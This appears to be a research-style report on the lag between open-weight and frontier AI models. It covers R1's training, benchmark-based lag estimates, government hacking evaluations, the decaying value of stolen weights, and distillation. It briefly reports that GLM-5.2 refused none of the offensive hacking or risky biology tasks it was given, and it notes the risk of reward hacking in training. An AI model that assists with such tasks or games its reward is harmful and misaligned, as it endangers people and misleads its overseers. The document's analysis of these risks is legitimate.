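Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. If all 16 are correct, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question.

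Training adjusts the weights θ to increase this quantity, averaged over all questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) × Σ [min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_i]

The ratio ρ_i is the probability that the adjusted model would write answer i, divided by the probability under the weights that wrote it. Increasing J makes the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit, so J stops increasing once a good answer becomes 1 + ε times as likely in one round. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which allowed an elevenfold increase. D_i penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this term a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

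An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing power.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. As training went on, the model wrote longer answers and began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training, it suddenly started to write "wait" much more often before reconsidering a step.

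But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single answer, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, DeepSeek kept the correct ones, and people and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples, training it to imitate them. Finally, it again ran reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, this time adding a reward for staying in one language.

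In the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model write several answers to each of a large set of questions and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other tasks, then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable questions with general requests. For the general requests, one AI model scored the answers for helpfulness and another scored them for safety. DeepSeek had trained the first on V3's ratings of pairs of answers and the second on answers labelled safe or unsafe. To limit the risk of reward hacking, it used these two models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

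Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Codeforces rating | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | User preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the first examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After reasoning practice | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
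| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The small set of examples made the model better at following instructions but much worse at maths, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, explains that reasoning skills are fragile at first, so DeepSeek built them up with strict rules before it introduced the less reliable judgments of other models. R1-Zero was already level with o1 on GPQA-Diamond. The later stages mainly made the model more useful as a product, though its science score fell by a few points.

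### Why the second wait was shorter

Most of the computing power behind R1 went into V3, before the reasoning training began. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations and R1 took about 4 × 10^24, including V3. By those estimates, the reasoning training took about 0.6 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly 15% of R1's total and about a sixtieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

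DeepSeek's own accounts make the step look cheap too. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 took another 80 hours, for a total of less than 12 days. Including the preparation of training examples, the work used 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the cost of V3, the researchers' salaries and the trial runs on a smaller model of 30 billion weights. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. It estimates that training o1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as R1, but calls this a speculative guess. The estimate assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little computing power to turn it into o1.

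To match GPT-4, rivals had to build a new base model, which takes far more chips and time than the method DeepSeek needed to match o1-preview. That method gets more out of a base model, and DeepSeek was already building one that was good enough, V3. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks for the earlier generation of models, V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

A strong base model could come from a developer that had not been the closest before. In November 2024, Time suggested that the gap between open and closed models might shrink further if Meta published Llama 4. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the larger one, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 132.7 on the ECI, lower than o1-preview and almost seven points below R1.

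The four months between o1-preview and R1 also leave out DeepSeek's earlier work. It had already developed GRPO, and Cloutier and colleagues recall that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think. A rival that started from nothing when OpenAI released o1-preview would presumably have taken longer.

DeepSeek also needed a base model, V3-Base, to train R1. It released V3 on 26 December 2024, seven and a half months after GPT-4o and 25 days before R1, though it probably had the base model somewhat earlier. It published V3-Base along with V3, so from then on other developers could download a suitable base model instead of training their own.

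## How far behind the best models are followers in 2026?

Estimates of the lag range from about two to eight months for general ability and from four to seven months for hacking. Nearly all of these are backward lags, and the time to match is usually longer.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, contains four different estimates of the lag, all from a single year. Two government institutes have published their own. The US institute, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best models. CAISI (2026) later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. The British institute, UK AISI, tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

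| Date | Source | Follower | Tests | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | open-weight models since 2023 | ECI | 3.5 months |
| December 2025 (end of data) | Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
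| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general ability | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | open-weight models | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 months at release, 3.1 on 3 December |

### One index, several answers

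Three of these figures come from the same index, the ECI. For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI drew one line through the successive best closed models and another through the best open-weight ones, then averaged how many months apart the lines were at each score. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if its score was not significantly lower. The average includes mid-2024, when Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the gap briefly closed.

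In May 2026, Epoch AI averaged the gap over days instead of scores, and only over the first five months of the year. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening, especially since four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months, partly because it used a stricter rule for what counts as a match. Two models matched only if their scores were within one point, whereas the 90% interval for GPT-5's score alone is 11 points wide. The average also includes the 14 months a Chinese model took to match GPT-4, and it excludes American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B. When the data ended, no Chinese model had beaten o3, which was then eight months old.

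The score gap is a check on the four-month figure. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the frontier, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap equals 6.9 months. That is much closer to the six months Epoch AI gets under its stricter rule than to four months.

A score gap is harder to interpret as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. On the ECI, 2.7% of GPT-5.5's score is 4.3 points, or 3.7 months of progress. On CAISI's scale, it is 34 points, or less than three weeks of progress, since the frontier there rose by about 460 points in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both scales have an arbitrary zero, so adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any model.

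Time to match is longer than any of these averages and varies less. On Epoch AI's scores, the first open-weight model to beat o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release. Open-weight models took 8.4 months to match GPT-5. They took at most 8.2 months to match Gemini 3 Pro, if scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3 is right and we count to 27 July 2026, the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights.

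Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all reached about GPT-5's level within 17 days of each other in April 2026, eight months or more after OpenAI, so the lag for GPT-5 does not depend on one company's timetable.

Closed American rivals are much quicker. The same scores give the months each developer needed to release a model at least as good:

| Model to match | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Moonshot |
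|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4 | – | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

Anthropic took six months to match GPT-5, or 3.6 months if Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.1 points lower, counts as a match. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, presumably because GPT-5.2 was nearly finished when Google released its model. If a stolen copy took a month to set up, a lab in OpenAI's position would gain nothing by stealing the model on release day. The same theft would have saved about seven months for anyone waiting for a comparable model they could download.

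### Is CAISI's eight months too long?

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the longest in the table, and DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only two months. CAISI's scores make it possible to see where the difference comes from. Six of its nine benchmarks are widely used tests of science, maths and software engineering. The others are the private programming test PortBench, the restricted abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test that CAISI built. These are simple averages of the scores:

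| Benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six widely used tests | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 | 40.7% | 56.3% | 76.0% |

On the six familiar tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 2.6 months earlier. CAISI's data therefore come close to reproducing DeepSeek's claim, but only without the other three tests, on which V4 Pro was nearly 16 points behind Opus 4.6.

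One objection to CAISI's method is that those three tests carry half of the total weight, because the five fields count equally and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. Someone who gave abstract puzzles less weight than science would get a shorter lag from the same results.

The hacking score is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. Outsiders cannot easily check PortBench, because CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of the benchmark when it published the results.

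Another objection is that CAISI limited how much text a model could process, to 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and the hacking test. A model that needs more text to reach an answer is more likely to reach the limit first. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. The limits were the same for every model, which makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a thief with plenty of chips could let a model run for longer.

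There is a strong argument for CAISI's choice of hard tests, however. Even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% to 93% on the three maths benchmarks, which left little room for a better model to score higher. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by only four points on the six familiar tests, but by 35 points on the other three. The near-tie with Opus 4.6 partly reflects how easy the tests had become.

CAISI's result also agrees with the ECI better than it appears to from the headline figures. Both scales include GPT-5.4 mini (749 on CAISI's scale, 148.7 on the ECI) and Opus 4.6 (999 and 155.3). A straight line between them converts DeepSeek V4 Pro's CAISI score of 800 to about 150.1 on the ECI, almost exactly GPT-5's 150.0. This conversion is rough, but it puts V4 Pro only 1.5 points below Kimi K2.6. V4 Pro's lag would be 6.5 months measured from GPT-5 Pro and 8.5 months measured from GPT-5. Most of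 the apparent disagreement between eight months and four therefore comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for ties, and some of the rest arises because CAISI tested a slightly weaker model.

### Familiar tests and unfamiliar ones

The choice of benchmarks can nearly double the measured lag, even when the lag is calculated the same way. In spring 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. These figures come from about 110 score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public.

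The private figure may be somewhat too high, because two of the private test sets were not fully closed to the leaders. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI had to send their puzzles to the companies' servers to test closed models. If this raised the closed models' scores, they would have crossed the thresholds too early, making the gap look longer than it was. But developers also train for the kinds of task in private tests, so the lag in ordinary work, which nobody has measured well, could be longer still.

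How far behind a follower is also depends on the type of task. In CAISI's (2025) evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 93% on a set of competition maths problems, against 92% for the three-month-old GPT-5. It also beat Claude Opus 4, then five and a half months old, on science questions. But it scored 56% on software engineering, against 67% for Opus 4, and was behind on both hacking benchmarks. The same model was thus less than three months behind in maths and more than five months behind in software engineering.

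GLM-5.2 shows the same spread on newer tests. It came out in June 2026, and testers matched it to different closed models:

| Tests | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI's general tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
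| UK AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 7 months |

The follower and the measure are the same in every row, so only the tests can explain why the longest lag is twice the shortest. Estimates from similar tests roughly agree. Tests with short, familiar problems give lags of three to six months, and tests with long or private problems give lags of six to ten months.

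### Hacking and furniture

UK AISI's two hacking figures differ mainly in the length of the task. The Decoder reports that the short tests are 70 problems at four levels of difficulty, from work that needs no technical training to problems for experts. They cover finding software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking codes. In the other tests, called cyber ranges, a model has to attack a simulated computer network by itself, step by step. An early mistake can spoil the later steps, which may be why followers are further behind on these tests.

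In internal tests, UK AISI found that open-weight models from the start of 2025 lagged the best models in hacking by 6 to 10 months. By its count, that lag has since narrowed by two or three months, while the general lag on the ECI has not clearly changed.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, using a version of the ECI built only from hacking tests. This agrees with UK AISI's result for long attacks and is longer than its result for short ones. The top open-weight model by then was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2.

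A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or risky biology tasks it was given.

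Epoch AI's furniture assembly test measures a very different skill. Models look at 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, taken from three builds, and have to reason about how the parts fit together. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If progress was steady, a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points. The sample is small, but the lag is similar to those for long hacking tasks, and few developers are likely to have trained specifically for this test.

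### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many commentators concluded that China's lag had almost gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

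Some results support the figure of a few weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was then 49 days old. On a test of professional office tasks, Kimi K3 scored 1,668, compared with 1,600 for Opus 4.8, 1,760 for Fable 5, and 1,190 for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K3 also ranked first, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when people chose between web pages that models had built.

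The lag is longer on other tests. Artificial Analysis also has a Progress Index, designed for comparing models over time. Raschka finds that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on that index when its weights came out on 27 July. That was 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, on 23 April. On the ECI, the lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%.

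Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3 also wrote about 130 million tokens during Artificial Analysis's tests, roughly twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six leading models compared. When two models have the same score, the one that needs less computing is more useful to someone with few chips. A thief might therefore still prefer the stolen model if it reached the same answers with less computing.

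The clearest evidence that followers are more than weeks behind comes from hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two, one of which used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious outcome was running any code on the victim's machine. The most capable American models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

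The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do against a well-protected company.

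The institutes call their assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on the Chrome test alone. They do not estimate the lag in months, so the result cannot simply be added to the earlier estimates. They also tested the American models without the safeguards that ordinary customers face, which is the right comparison for weight theft because a thief could remove those safeguards.

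### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the latest count

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Raschka finds that it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when the weights came out. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had followed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) treats the 93 days as the time Moonshot took to catch up, but 29 of those days came after it published the weights.

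These results also put an upper limit on the time followers took to match Fable 5, the leading Claude model of June. By Raschka's count, Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have scored higher than the original Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release, so matching Fable 5 took at most 4.9 months. That is much shorter than the eight months measured on the ECI for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This could mean that followers have sped up, but lags measured on the Artificial Analysis indexes were shorter than those on the ECI for earlier models too.

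The score gap nearly closed in October after the announcement, but six weeks later it was as wide as before. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a column on the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that publishing the weights would cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was again 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes.

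American open-weight models are further behind. The best of them, Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December, and performed at about the level of Fable 5. This lag hardly affects the incentive to steal a model, because a would-be thief can download the better Chinese model instead.

### Has anyone matched Claude Mythos Preview?

In December 2026, it was still unsettled how far followers were behind Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April. Fortune (2026) called Kimi K3 a "Mythos-level" model and wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. But Kimi K3 scored below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index and well below the best American models at hacking, the skill for which Mythos Preview was best known. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview's gain in hacking ability among the largest since it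 began testing.

A closed rival may have come close to Mythos Preview almost at once. UK AISI names OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, as the other model with a jump of that size. UK AISI does not rank the two models as equal, but OpenAI was evidently only weeks away from a comparable advance. Stealing Mythos Preview would have saved OpenAI far less time than it would have saved a group that had to wait for open weights.

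Among open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best candidate for having matched Mythos Preview, but no published hacking test shows that it has. It passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, but Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, and he warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's October report, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, doesn't settle the question either. Six to seven months before the report's publication is mid-March to mid-April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared. But if Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release, which was in August at the latest, the model had only matched the frontier of February or earlier.

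Most likely, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview in hacking by early December, which would make the time to match more than seven months and still growing. That would not be unusually slow, since scaling01 forecast a match in general ability for March 2027, and even the early end of its 90% band falls in late December 2026.

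## Does matching last year's model close the gap to the leader?

A follower that matches last year's best model is still behind, because the leader has released better ones since. Followers have matched past models many times, but matching the current leader is much harder. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to set a new high on the ECI since 2023 was American. The four models that set new highs in the first half of 2026 were also American.

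### A follower that is always seven months late

Suppose the leader's score rises at a constant rate g, and the follower repeats the leader's path L months later. At time t:

leader's score = F + g × t

follower's score = F + g × (t − L)

score gap = g × L

If the leader improves at a steady rate and the follower always matches its scores after the same delay, the gap between them stays constant. For example, if the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower is seven months late, the follower is about 8.2 points behind today and will be just as far behind in ten years, even though it will by then have matched everything the leader released in the first nine years and five months.

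The rate of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI, which drew a straight line through the 13 models that set a new high between September 2024 and June 2026. The line starts at 137 with OpenAI's first reasoning models and reaches 162 with Claude Fable 5.

Real scores rise in steps, but they follow much the same pattern. The table compares the best open-weight model on each of five dates with Gemini 3 Pro, a fixed target, and with the frontier model at that time. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 version of the index, so they differ slightly from earlier ones.

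| Date | Best open-weight model | ECI | Points behind Gemini 3 Pro | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 0 (4.3 ahead) | 5.2 |

In seven months, open-weight models gained six of the seven points they needed to match Gemini 3 Pro, but fell further behind the frontier. Kimi K3 then halved the gap to the frontier in a day, leaving 5.2 points, or more than four months of progress at the usual rate.

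### Eight points or four months?

If the lag is constant, dividing the score gap by the leader's rate of improvement should give the lag. For January to May 2026, the average gap of 8 points converts to 6.9 months, but Epoch AI's figure for the average lag was four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for ties. The frontier gains 4.7 points in four months, so the rule in effect ignores about 3 of the 8 points, while the score gap includes all 8.

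The stricter rule gives six months. The remaining difference of about a month is within the margin of error, since the 90% interval for the score gap corresponds to 6.0 to 9.4 months.

### When the leader speeds up

The score gap can widen even if the follower's lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A follower seven months behind would then have trailed by 3.5 points, compared with 8.2 at today's rate. To keep the gap at 3.5 points as the leader sped up, the follower would have had to cut its lag from seven months to three.

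The conversion from points to months also depends on the speed. At the old rate, an 8-point gap would amount to 16 months.

Estimates of the speed-up vary. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of ability. On three of them, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models fit best, and the line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

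The three that sped up consist largely of maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train their models. The frontier may have sped up less in other skills, where the same lag would then produce a smaller score gap. Scores published since November 2026 may not be exactly comparable with these, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index that month.

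### Steady lag or convergence?

To close the gap, a follower has to improve faster than the leader for a long time. If it is 8 points behind and gains 20 points a year while the leader gains 14, it will catch up in 16 months. Along the way, each new frontier model would take less time to match than the one before. A short backward lag on the day the follower releases a model is much weaker evidence of catching up than that trend, because the lag starts growing again the next day.

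By 1 September 2026, open-weight models had passed ten of the 13 models on Epoch AI's trend line:

| Frontier model | Release | First open-weight model to score higher | Months to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 (July 2025) | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 (July 2025) | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
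| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 |

Rivals took an average of 6.8 months to match a frontier model, with an average of 6.5 for the first five models and 7.1 for the last five. The times vary because a strong release can pass several models at once, as Kimi K3 did, but they do not get shorter overall. The next model on the line, GPT-5.4 Pro, was still unmatched after 5.9 months.

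These figures support Nathan Lambert's argument in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the gap is holding steady at about six months. Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models and works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2. He argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so he finds it overblown when people claim, every four to six months after a new open-weight release, that open models have never been closer to the best closed ones.

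Lambert is nevertheless surprised that open models have stayed so close, given how much more the leading American companies can spend. He thinks a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely future. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly gives a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models.

Lambert also distrusts the indexes that make the gap look smaller. An average can hide a very poor result on one test, and he thinks the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter in practice. But that argument is hard to test, and he does not offer a better measure.

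Cloutier and colleagues believe followers are speeding up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or 6 months in the current era of agents, depending on the closed model. They conclude that the time halves with each era, which would make it about 17 months in the first.

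That series is short, and the latest figure depends on the choice of model. The 4.8-month figure is the time Kimi K2.6 took to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because many experts date the new era from its release. On the ECI, it was 3 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out six days earlier and which rivals took 8.2 months to match. The 6-month figure is for GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks.

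Leaders have also been releasing models more often. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. In the time followers took to match a frontier model, leaders released two or three new ones in each of the first two eras and about three or four in the third. Each release may be a smaller improvement now, but the number of releases it takes followers to catch up has not fallen.

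Cloutier and colleagues do not expect the gap to close permanently either. They describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done.

Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. But 51 days after Llama's release, OpenAI released o1-mini, which widened the gap between Llama and the best closed model from 1.0 to 7.7 points in the September 2026 scores.

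Kimi K3 also came close to the top. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to the better software Anthropic provides around Fable and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Among the major open-weight models that Raschka lists, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release, at 64 days. But more than two years earlier, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind, and two models released in between, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 on the same index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

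The best evidence that the gap is closing is UK AISI's finding that open-weight models' lag in hacking has shortened, though even there they were still months behind.

### How a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model stays as capable as it was when the thief copied it. Meanwhile, the leader's models improve, and so do the models the thief could have built or downloaded instead. The thief's advantage is how much better the stolen model is than the best of those alternatives.

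Take a thief seven months behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. The thief steals the leader's newest model, with a score of 160, on the day of its release:

| Months since theft | Leader's best model | Stolen model | Thief's best alternative | Advantage from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 160 | 151.8 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 161.2 | 160 | 153.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 163.5 | 160 | 155.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 165.8 | 160 | 157.7 | 2.3 |
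| 7 | 168.2 | 160 | 160.0 | 0 |

The advantage gained from the theft shrinks by 1.2 points a month. After seven months the thief is again 8.2 points behind the leader, where it would have been without the theft, unless it has used the stolen model to speed up its own work.

If the leader gained only 6 points a year, the advantage would start at 3.5 points and also reach zero after seven months. Faster progress by the leader therefore makes the stolen model more useful at first, but doesn't make the advantage last longer.

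A delay in setting up the model costs more than the lost time suggests, because the thief loses the months in which the advantage is largest. Adding up the advantage over the whole period, with a set-up delay of D months, gives

total advantage = ½ × g × (L − D)²

where g is now in points per month. Without a delay, the total is 28.6 point-months, meaning points of advantage multiplied by the months they last. A one-month delay reduces the time saved by a seventh, from seven months to six, but the total advantage by more than a quarter, to 21. This treats every point as equally valuable, which is a simplification. A thief who needs one particular ability may lose nothing until an alternative model has it too.

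A stolen model's advantage can decline unevenly. A thief who stole Gemini 3 Pro at release would have stayed ahead of every open-weight model for 8.2 months. But after 4.6 months, GLM-5.1 was only 2.2 points behind, close enough that the two models' uncertainty intervals overlapped. For nearly half of the 8.2 months, the thief would have had little measurable advantage over someone who downloaded a model for free.

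To stay level with the leader, the thief would have to keep stealing new models. That would mean a theft about every seven weeks at the recent pace of frontier releases.

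## How much of the catching up comes from training on the leader's outputs?

A follower can train its model on answers from a stronger one, a technique called distillation. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale without permission. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. That could save a follower from a few weeks to more than a year, depending on how much of the training distillation replaces.

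### Copying probabilities and copying answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form of distillation in 2015. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the original form, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

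loss = −Σ p_k × ln q_k

Here p_k is the teacher's probability for token k, q_k is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can follow:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Student before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |

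The student's loss is 0.60, and it would fall to 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne.

Hinton and colleagues strengthened this second kind of lesson by softening the probabilities. A model computes them from a raw score z_k for each token, and the softened version divides the scores by a temperature T first:

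p_k = exp(z_k / T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j / T)

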